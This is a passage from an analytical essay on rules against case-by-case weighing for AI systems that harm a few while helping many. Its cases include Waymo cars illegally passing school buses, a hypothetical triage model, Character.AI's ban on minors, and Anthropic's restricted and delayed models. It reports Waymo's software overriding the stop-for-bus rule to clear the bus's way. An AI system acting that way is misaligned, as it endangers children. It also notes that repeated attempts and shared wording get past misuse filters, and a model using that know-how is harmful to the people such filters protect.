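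Hooker also includes a rule to prevent disasters, even if this means breaking other rules. Under this rule, a regulator could release a diagnostic system during an epidemic before its trials finished. It is hard to say what counts as a disaster. If losing 100 lives a year among a million patients is enough, most national medical systems would qualify for an exception, and the ordinary rule would rarely apply.

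### Thresholds

Some deontologists reach a similar position from the opposite starting point. Under threshold deontology, which the American legal philosopher Michael Moore has defended, a constraint binds until the results of respecting it become bad enough. A threshold deontologist might say that a hospital must not use a system that kills patients who would otherwise have lived, even if it saves twice as many, but may use it if it saves a thousand times as many.

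This sounds much like Hooker's disaster rule, but the reasons differ. Hooker justifies a constraint by the good results of people generally accepting it, so new evidence about those results could remove it. A threshold deontologist thinks the constraint is owed to the person it protects, so the hospital may still owe that person's family an apology or compensation even if overriding the constraint was justified.

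Larry Alexander, another American legal philosopher, objected that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, killing one person to save 999 is wrong and killing one to save 1,000 is not, even though one more person in danger hardly seems enough to change what is owed to the person who would be killed. Laws draw lines like this, and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour is reasonable even though driving at 31 is not much more dangerous. But a legislature can choose a convenient number, whereas a moral theory is supposed to explain why its number is right.

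AI systems raise the further problem of what to count towards the threshold. The triage system saves a net 100 lives a year, so it would reach a threshold of 1,000 lives after ten years. If we count only a single hospital, where it treats 10,000 patients and saves one life a year, it would in practice never reach the threshold. The system treats each patient the same way under both descriptions. A developer just short of the threshold could pass it by selling to more hospitals or by describing its plans over a longer period.

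A ratio of deaths prevented to deaths caused avoids this, because it stays the same however many hospitals or years the developer counts. But under a pure ratio, killing one person to save eleven would be judged the same way as killing a million to save eleven million, and many threshold deontologists would want a higher ratio as the number of victims grows.

### A presumption against predictive systems

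In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue for a rule about a whole class of systems. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about them based on those predictions. COMPAS is one of their examples.

They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight especially consequential uses for close study, and found that the same seven problems affected all of them:

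- An accurate prediction does not tell officials which decision would help.
- The recorded outcome often differs from what officials care about. An arrest is not the same as a crime.
- The people a model judges differ from those in its training data.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict at all.
- Technical corrections cannot fully remove unequal performance between groups.
- Letting people contest decisions reduces the speed and savings that justified the system.
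- People change their behaviour once they know what the model rewards.

An example from Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) illustrates the first problem. A model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have sent home some of the people in most danger.

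The best evidence on the fourth problem comes from a contest organised by Matthew Salganik and colleagues. They gave 160 teams detailed data on thousands of American families and asked them to predict outcomes such as evictions and children's school grades. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple model with four variables.

Wang and colleagues argue that developers should bear the burden of evidence, because the problems are common to this class of systems and redesigning a system does not easily remove them. Someone who opposes a new system could therefore start from this record instead of proving everything again. Wang and colleagues do not claim that every such system does more harm than good.

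#### If people are worse

But judges without software also have to predict who will miss court, and they often do it badly. Using records of bail decisions in New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that releasing defendants according to a model's predictions could reduce missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 42% with no increase in missed dates. A presumption against the model might needlessly keep thousands of people in jail.

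These estimates assume that judges follow the model. Megan Stevenson found that when Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores, the number of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. This supports Wang and colleagues' point that better predictions may not lead to better decisions, though it's also evidence against relying on judges.

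Human judgement is only one alternative to a model. In a New York experiment by Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020), text-message reminders cut missed court dates by about a fifth, without anyone having to predict who would miss them. A court that compares a model only with a judge's guess may overlook a cheap measure that does nearly as well and doesn't jail anyone.

A presumption is reasonable here if developers can rebut it, but it would be a mistake to apply it to AI in general. Some of the same objections apply to the triage system, as the asthma case shows, but it mainly judges how ill someone is now, and doctors can soon check the answer. A robotaxi predicts what other drivers will do in the next few seconds. Neither task is much like predicting whether a stranger will commit a crime within two years.

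### Three legal designs

Laws already use both fixed rules and case-by-case weighing. Some forbid a use outright, some require weighing benefits against risks, and some require manufacturers to repair a dangerous fault even if the product is safe on average.

| Design | Example | What decides the matter | Do overall benefits excuse the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Whether the use falls under the prohibition | No |
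| Balance | US review of medical devices and, less clearly, Article 9 of the AI Act | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Yes, in medical review |
| Defect standard | US vehicle safety law | Whether a fault creates an unreasonable risk | No |

#### Bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids particular uses of AI, including scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified bad treatment, inferring employees' emotions at work, and predicting solely from a profile or personality traits that someone will commit a crime. A company cannot defend such a system by showing that it helps more people than it harms.

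These bans have exceptions. Employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places to look for a missing person or prevent an imminent threat to life, if national law allows it and they have authorisation. This is a written form of threshold deontology, because the legislature decided in advance which emergencies are serious enough to justify an exception, so that police would not have to weigh privacy against safety each time they wanted to use a camera.

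Article 5 has applied since February 2, 2025, and breaches can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

#### Balancing

Article 9, the risk-management rule for high-risk systems, was originally due to apply to uses such as hiring and welfare from August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone this to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, the bans are in force, but the duty to manage remaining risk does not yet apply.

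Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the remaining risk to be judged acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, but it does not specify how benefits should count in that judgement. For most uses outside regulated products, the developer makes the judgement itself, which brings back the bias that rules were supposed to control.

The US Food and Drug Administration's regulations are more explicit about this balance. They treat a device as safe when the probable health benefits of its intended use outweigh the probable risks, given adequate instructions and warnings. The agency assesses the riskiest devices and new kinds of device this way before they are sold. Makers of most AI devices use an easier route, showing that their product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. That comparison could miss a fault that both products share.

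#### Defects

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal agency approves a model before sale. If a manufacturer learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety, it must report the defect and repair it. The law calls this a recall, but it often leaves the vehicle in use, unlike a recall under the EU's AI Act.

Courts have not required many people to get hurt before a regulator can act. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court in Washington held that a vehicle can have a defect if a significant number of parts fail in ordinary use, where "significant" means more than trivial. In a 1977 case about steering parts that broke, the same court rejected General Motors' argument that the risk was too small to matter. It held that the law was meant to prevent serious injuries and that the regulator did not have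 to wait for them.

A manufacturer can ask to be excused from a recall if a defect has no real consequence for safety, but it can't offset a steering fault by proving that its brakes are better than average. Waymo faced this rule in 2024, when its cars were hitting gates and chains. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, records discussions between the company and the agency about the "comparative risk" of automated cars. Waymo had already updated every car, but in May 2025 it decided to recall them anyway to meet its reporting obligations.

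### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. This rule is fixed, so a driver who sees no children and thinks passing would be harmless must still wait.

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped and then drove around the front of the bus. It passed the arm that guides children across the road, near students who were getting off, and then the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

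Austin's school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses, and by November 20 it had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one case, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents.

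#### The fault

Waymo explained the cause in its recall report of December 10, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With that version, a car waiting at a stopped bus could calculate that it might be blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

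This is a small example of what can go wrong when a system weighs considerations that a rule was meant to exclude. Keeping out of a bus's way is normally sensible, but the law requires a driver to wait for children even if that means being in the way. Waymo's repair restored the rule's priority, so avoiding an obstruction no longer outweighed staying still.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October. On October 30 an internal committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and the company installed it between November 5 and 17. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, as one would expect with shared software.

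#### Austin's request

In a letter on November 20, the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., just over eight hours of every school day, until it could "guarantee its vehicles will comply with the law". Five of the 19 violations had happened after November 5, when Waymo told the district that it had updated the software. Waymo did not finish installing the update until November 17, so some of those cars may still have had the old version.

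Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the director of the regulator's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to, and whether it would file a recall.

Waymo refused to stop, and Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). When Waymo announced the recall on December 5, it said its cars now handled stopped buses better than human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, added that they had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

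Both sides had a point. No driver can guarantee never to break the law, and the district did not ask human drivers to stay home in the afternoon. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the cameras now record just over 7,000 illegal passes a year, compared with 10,000 to 12,000 before the district adopted the current system. By mid-January, Waymo cars had committed 24 of that school year's violations. If human drivers had committed around 3,500 by then, Waymo's share was about 0.7%.

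That doesn't establish that Waymo did better than people. Its cars did worse if they made up less than 0.7% of the traffic that met stopped buses, and they quite likely did. Even a tenth of the recalled fleet would be only about 300 cars in Austin, a city of roughly a million people, though each would drive more than a private car. The regulator's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025) asked Waymo, among other things, how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. That number would make it possible to calculate the rate properly.

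There was also a reason to treat the fleet differently from 24 careless drivers. A district official, Pickford, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". Since every car runs the same software, the fleet could be counted as one driver with 24 violations, who would probably have lost their licence. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because no single driver covers as many miles as a fleet, but the fines had clearly not worked on Waymo as they did on people.

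#### After the repair

In December, Waymo tested two cars for four hours in the district's car park, with seven buses the district supplied. Ekbatani quotes the district's transport director as saying two or three more violations followed.

One of the January incidents had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on East Oltorf Street. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, counts six vehicles that passed the bus, including five driven by people.

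A comparison with human drivers would be fairly favorable to Waymo here. But fixing only the driving software might not have prevented the violation, because the car had stopped and a person gave it the wrong answer. The vehicle regulator's definition of the system under investigation covers this possibility by including related systems "on or off the vehicle".

On November 6, 2026, the regulator replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which covers 2,895 vehicles and examines whether an earlier repair worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, reports that the regulator had identified "a large number" of incidents, most of them after Waymo finished installing the repair on November 17, 2025. The regulator kept the total confidential. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles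 Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator will look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars significantly and had received no school bus citations since March.

Most of the incidents could have happened after the repair even if the rate per mile had fallen by 80%. The fault was widespread for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, when the cars were driving about two million miles a week, or about 18 million miles in total. If the later incidents cover 25 school weeks at four million miles a week, the cars drove 100 million miles in that period, more than five times as many.

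But the later incidents show that the repair did not end the violations, which weakens Slotkin's argument that software updates quickly correct such faults. An update reaches every car within days, but it fixes the fault only if engineers have found the right causes.

### What each design would decide

#### A ban

Article 5 does not mention driverless cars, but a ban in the same style might forbid them to operate where children are boarding buses, which is close to what Austin requested. If Waymo had agreed when it got the letter, it would have avoided the five violations the district added to its count between then and mid-January, assuming they fell within the hours the district named.

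Some passengers would have gone by human-driven car instead. The insurance institute's overall crash rates imply nearly three more crashes for every million miles driven that way, although its Austin data were too limited to show a benefit in that city. Some of those drivers would also have passed school buses. The request was easier to defend as a temporary measure, while nobody knew whether the repair worked, than as a demand to wait for a guarantee that no driver could give.

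#### A balance

Weighing total benefits against remaining risk would have kept the cars on the road. No child had been hurt in the violations that Waymo linked to the fault, and there is good evidence that its cars injure fewer people overall.

But this kind of weighing can excuse almost any failure. If preventing hundreds of injuries counts in a company's favor, the company could use that to justify its cars passing buses and never repair them. A consequentialist should object to that too, because Waymo could repair the cars and keep their other benefits. Article 9 reflects this by requiring each risk to be reduced as far as is technically feasible, though the Act leaves most rules for cars to separate EU vehicle law.

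The remaining weakness of case-by-case weighing is that the result depends on who does it. Waymo and the school district looked at the same violations and reached opposite conclusions about the risk. If the developer did the weighing, Waymo's conclusion would have stood unless a regulator overruled it.

#### A defect standard

American vehicle law led to a recall without settling whether Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and still decided on December 2 to issue a recall. The company had already updated every car, so the recall changed nothing on the road that day. But it created a public account of the fault and a claim that the regulator could later check, as it does in its query of November 2026.

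The standard did not settle what should happen in Austin during the investigation. It allowed the cars to keep driving near schools, and more than a year after the first investigation began, the agency was still asking whether the repair had worked.

That is not inevitable. When Waymo recalled its cars in 2026 for entering closed freeway construction zones, it had no repair ready, and it restricted freeway driving until it did, according to NHTSA. The problem came back there too, and California banned Waymo from freeways in November after "recurring incursions" despite the company's corrections (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). By the end of the month, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls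 On The Same Day*, 2026).

#### The triage system

The designs also give different answers in the triage example.

| Design | Concentrated version | Scattered version |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on systems that kill patients who would otherwise live | Withhold | Withhold |
| Balance of total benefits and risks | Release, and exclude the rare-condition patients if possible | Release |
| Defect standard | Release, but repair the missing question | Release, with nothing specific to repair |

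A ban would lead to 100 more deaths a year in either version. A defect standard works well for the concentrated version, because engineers can identify the question that the system fails to ask. It does little for the 50 people who die in the scattered version, because their deaths have no known common cause. If researchers later traced most of those deaths to a gene variant, the regulator would have a fault to act on.

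Weighing total benefits against total harms is a good way to decide whether hospitals should have a triage system or a city should have robotaxis, provided someone other than the developer checks the evidence. The decision whether to let a known, repairable fault continue should instead follow a fixed rule, because the duty to repair it doesn't depend on how well the rest of the system performs.

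But the two decisions are connected. The case for releasing a faulty triage system and repairing it later depended on the repair working. Each failed repair makes it less plausible that the next one will work, so a regulator deciding whether to let a company expand should count its failed repairs against it.

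## Restricting use instead of withholding

When Waymo had no fix for its cars' mistakes in freeway construction zones, it restricted freeway driving and kept its taxis running on other roads. A hospital can similarly restrict the concentrated version of the triage system. The rare condition is already in patients' records, so the hospital can send the 50,000 people who have it to nurses and let the system rank everyone else. Each year 20 patients with the condition and 270 others would then die, a total of 290, compared with 300 if the system ranks everyone and 400 if it isn't used at all.

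It also puts nobody at greater risk than under the nurses, so an ex ante contractualist can accept it as readily as a consequentialist.

### When the screen makes mistakes

Records can be wrong or incomplete. Suppose the hospital's screen excludes a share s of the patients with the rare condition, and wrongly excludes a share f of ordinary patients. Excluded patients face the nurses' death rate and the rest face the system's:

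- patients with the rare condition: 20s + 30(1 − s) = 30 − 10s deaths
- ordinary patients: 380f + 270(1 − f) = 270 + 110f deaths

Total deaths are therefore 300 + 110f − 10s. Screening leads to fewer deaths than releasing the system to everyone only if f is less than s/11.

| Screen | s | f | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, everyone uses the system | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 290 |
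| Fairly accurate | 0.9 | 0.05 | 296.5 |
| Less accurate | 0.9 | 0.10 | 302 |
| Half of all patients, at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 350 |
| Everyone excluded | 1 | 1 | 400 |

The limit on f is strict because ordinary patients outnumber those with the condition by 19 to 1. The fairly accurate screen excludes 45,000 patients correctly and 47,500 by mistake. The screen is still worth using because a patient with the condition gains about 1.7 times as much from seeing a nurse as an ordinary patient loses. If only 50 patients in a million had the condition, even a screen that found all of them would be worth using only if it wrongly excluded fewer than about 86 others. A screen based on a note in the medical record might be that precise, unlike one that guesses from symptoms.

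Almost any screen is still better than withholding the system. Even sending half of all patients to nurses at random would save 50 lives a year.

The hospital cannot screen out scattered failures this way, because nothing in the records distinguishes the 50 patients whom the system will fail. If it excludes a share e of all patients, it protects that share of the 50 but loses the same share of the 150 whom the system would have saved. Deaths are then 300 − 50e + 150e = 300 + 100e, so excluding more patients increases deaths.

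### Excluding minors from Character.AI

In October 2025 Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, announced that it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s by November 25. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company first limited these conversations to two hours a day, promised a new age-checking system, and planned substitutes such as making videos and stories with the characters. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected the company to lose about 10% of its 20 million users.

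Character.AI was facing several lawsuits, at least one connected to a teenager's suicide. But it also cited concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The ban was therefore a response to predictable harm from ordinary use, as well as to misuse and occasional dangerous replies.

The chatbot's age limit is harder to enforce than the triage screen. Patients with the rare condition have no reason to hide it, since nurses are safer for them, but teenagers who enjoy the chatbot have a reason to lie about their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the company's enforcement as weak and mentions anecdotal reports that young people still get access. In *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), children also describe uneven enforcement of a social media ban. One had given TikTok their real age and still kept the account.

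Companies can instead infer age from behaviour. Character.AI began by looking at the type of character a user chose, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. A study of Reddit posts, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), gives a rough idea of how accurate such guesses can be. It used a language model to pick out posts that 13- to 17-year-olds had probably written. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model found 74% of those labelled as teenagers' and wrongly picked about 1.6% of the rest, a rate implied by the study's other figures. If a tenth of a service's users were minors, a screen with those error rates would miss about a quarter of them, and about one in six of the people it excluded would be adults. Nobody verified the posters' ages, so the true error rates could be worse.

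#### A different version for the group

OpenAI chose a milder measure, ChatGPT for Teens, which it began introducing on August 19, 2026. This version aims to filter out content that promotes self-harm, violence or eating disorders. Koh (2026), in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*, reports that OpenAI automatically moves registered users to a teen account if its system detects that they are under 18. An adult moved by mistake loses some content but can still use the chatbot, so OpenAI can tolerate a higher f than a company that shuts people out. But if Character.AI was right that perfect content controls might not be enough, a filtered version solves only part of the problem.

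Koh wants governments to make age checks compulsory. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective approaches borrowed from social media policy, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The screening formula cannot settle this dispute because nobody has measured how much chatbots harm minors or how much they benefit everyone else.

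#### Adults and future owners

An age limit does not protect adults who are also at risk. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, told Nolan that the features that make children emotionally dependent also affect people over 18.

A voluntary limit also lasts only as long as the company wants it. When Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, 40 state attorneys general warned the court that the company's restrictions on minors were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction and that the sale would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18, but this exclusion does not stop the new owner from admitting minors again.

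### Passing hard cases to a person

A hospital cannot name the scattered version's victims in advance, but the system may report low confidence in its ranking when one of them arrives. Suppose nurses take over all the low-confidence cases. These include a share a of the 50 patients whom the system would otherwise kill, and a share b of the 150 whom it would save. Deaths are then

300 − 50a + 150b

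so referral saves lives only if b is less than a/3. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.05, deaths fall to 277.5.

Referral helps only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for deciding how to deploy language models, recommends reporting how a system's error rate on the cases it answers changes as it answers fewer of them. If the confidence score is useful, the error rate falls. *RADE* also cites evidence that language models can be overconfident. If the triage system made its 50 fatal mistakes with high confidence, *a* would be close to zero and referral would only waste the nurses' time.

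The people who take over can fail too. Abbas and colleagues note that reviewers, both experts and novices, tend to rely too much on automated suggestions. If the nurses could see the system's ranking and went along with it half the time, whether or not it was right, referral would save about 11 lives a year instead of 22.5. The hospital could ask nurses to make their own assessment before showing them the ranking. That would not have helped in Austin, where Waymo's remote assistant misjudged the school bus without any suggestion from the car.

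Referral also requires enough nurses. If the system refers 10% of a million patients a year, nurses have to assess 100,000 people, which may be impossible if the hospitals have moved most of their triage staff to other work.

Human checks mainly guard against error, but they can also limit misuse when they control what a system does. Abbas and colleagues describe a customer service assistant that may explain a refund but may not issue one without a separate check. The restriction protects the company from the assistant's mistakes and from customers who trick it.

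### A limit for each kind of failure

Abbas and colleagues divide failures into those with a defensible price, such as staff time wasted on a mistake, and severe ones, such as a serious clinical error. An operator subtracts the expected cost of the priced failures from the system's benefits. Each severe failure has its own maximum probability instead, which no amount of benefit can relax:

pₖ ≤ εₖ

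Here pₖ is the probability of severe failure k per request, and εₖ is the limit on that probability. The operator chooses the system with the highest net value among those that stay within every limit. A system that exceeds the limit on deaths is therefore ruled out, however much it shortens queues.

The limits must hold within each affected group as well as on average. Suppose a regulator allows at most 5 deaths per 10,000 patients. If everyone uses the concentrated version, the average is 3 per 10,000, which is within the limit, but the rate among patients with the rare condition is 6, which exceeds it. With the fairly accurate screen, 18 of the excluded patients with the condition die, as do 3 of those the screen misses. That is 21 out of 50,000, or 4.2 per 10,000, which is within the limit. The limit applies to the whole arrangement, including the nurses, not just to the software.

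This is a workable compromise between adding up all benefits and harms and banning any system that harms someone, but it can fail if a regulator ignores the baseline. A limit of 2.5 deaths per 10,000 would forbid the scattered version, which has a rate of 3, and leave patients with nurses, whose rate is 4. Abbas and colleagues also point out that operators benefit from loose limits and should not set them alone. They have not tested whether organisations that adopt their proposal make better decisions.

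### Limiting access to powerful models

Anthropic restricted some of its 2026 models mainly because of misuse. In April it gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. These organisations were to use it to secure their software. The danger was that the model would do exactly what an attacker asked. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

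If the trend continues, other models will reach the same level within months, so limited access gives defenders a head start but no lasting protection. Only the organisations Anthropic chose get that head start, and a small hospital with outdated software may need the help more than a large technology company.

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. These safeguards screen requests instead of people. A security engineer whose question looks like an attack gets an answer from the weaker model, but can still use the stronger one for other work.

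Misuse is harder to screen for than a medical condition because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse and share it. Later in the year, Anthropic decided that its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It paused the general release of new frontier models until the classifiers improved, according to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

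Developers could also use staged access to look for predictable errors, but it is a weak test for rare ones. Starting with a small group of hospitals would put fewer people at risk, but those hospitals would treat too few patients with the rare condition to reveal the fault.

### Delay

In his essay, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Johnson describes this as a delay to a model's release, but the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) is about training. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy and misuse it, and to improve the model's alignment, which should reduce harmful actions it takes without being asked. Amodei wrote that no incident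 had prompted the delay.

Anthropic is postponing one training run while the rest of its research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will have little effect on how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. Its model gives a median effect of two to three days, though *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls that a slight underestimate.

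Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period when AI increasingly automates its own development would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result does not independently support it.

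These estimates measure how much time a delay provides, but the delay's value also depends on what the developer repairs in that time. In the triage example, each six weeks of withholding the system for a repair leads to about 13 more deaths than using the repaired system would, and the wait is pointless if nobody works on the repair. Outsiders can't easily check what Anthropic achieves during its six-week delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was about to use its computers for other work anyway. Johnson reports that outside evaluators, including the research group METR, now have "employee-like access" to the company's models. That access could help answer such questions if the evaluators are allowed to publish what they find.

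Lifland doubts that short delays are enough. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers stopping development "infeasible and undesirable", as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

### When a restricted system stops being worth running

Age checks, misuse filters and standby nurses all cost money, and a restriction can make a system too expensive to keep. Organisations often decide whether to keep a system on grounds other than safety. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed academic and industry writing on why organisations decide not to build AI systems or stop using them, then examined cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. They grouped the reasons into six categories. These are ethical concerns,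 stakeholder feedback, development problems, organisational dynamics, limited resources, and law. Many of the reasons in real cases were unrelated to ethics.

A regulator therefore has to consider how a developer will respond to a restriction. If the triage developer withdrew the system because the screen was too expensive, deaths would rise from about 290 to 400, even though the regulator meant only to protect patients with the rare condition. Hospitals could share the cost of the screen, which would be much lower per life saved than the cost of losing the system.

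Chappidi and Singh do not treat abandonment as good or bad in itself. It can stop a system that never worked or one that would have helped people. A company that drops a product because it loses money may still call the decision responsible, so its stated reason is weak evidence that the system was too dangerous to use.

### What the excluded are owed

Patients with the rare condition are no worse off than before if nurses still assess them as well. But a hospital that uses software for 95% of its patients may let its nurse triage decline. If the risk under the nurses rose from 4 to 6 in 10,000, excluding these patients from the software would no longer protect them. The hospital therefore owes them the standard of care they had before it bought the system, not just access to the remaining staff.

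The excluded group also has a reason to want the fault repaired. If the system worked as well for them as for everyone else, about 14 of them would die each year instead of 20. Exclusion makes the repair less urgent for the developer, because the system no longer causes deaths it could be blamed for. A hospital could counter this by making part of the developer's payment depend on extending the system safely to the excluded group. Withdrawing the system entirely would make everyone else worse off without helping that group.

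The screen excludes some ordinary patients by mistake. In the case with 296.5 deaths, between five and six of these patients die each year who would have lived if the system had ranked them. The hospital owes patients excluded by mistake a quick way to correct their records. Likewise, a chatbot company owes adults it has classified as children a way to prove their age, ideally without the company keeping a copy of their passports.

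Restrictions against misuse impose a different kind of loss, because they make honest users give up access for other people's safety. A security researcher, for example, may be denied a model that poses no special danger to the researcher. That gives the researcher a stronger claim to another route, such as applying for access as a vetted user.

Teenagers are the hardest case because the same chatbot can help and harm them. Namvarpour and colleagues found accounts of comfort, exploring identity and rehearsing difficult conversations, but also of dependence and neglected schoolwork. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts on Reddit forums for parents and for teenagers, and found that teenagers mentioned benefits more often than parents did (40% compared with 30%). Neither study shows how common these experiences are among all users, but a regulator who consulted only parents could underestimate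 the benefits teenagers would lose under a ban.

Users who depend on a chatbot can also suffer when they lose it. Jain called Character.AI's ban a good first step but objected that the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young users. One person in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues built a replacement for a chatbot platform because they could not bear to wait for access to return. Namvarpour and colleagues also review research that recommends giving users advance notice, support during the transition, and a way to keep their conversations.

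Character.AI gave four weeks' notice, gradually reduced minors' chat time and let them read their old chats. It mostly offered entertainment in exchange. Teenagers who had used the chatbot because nobody else was available at two in the morning needed a person to talk to, and the company should have helped them find one because it had encouraged them to rely on the chatbot.
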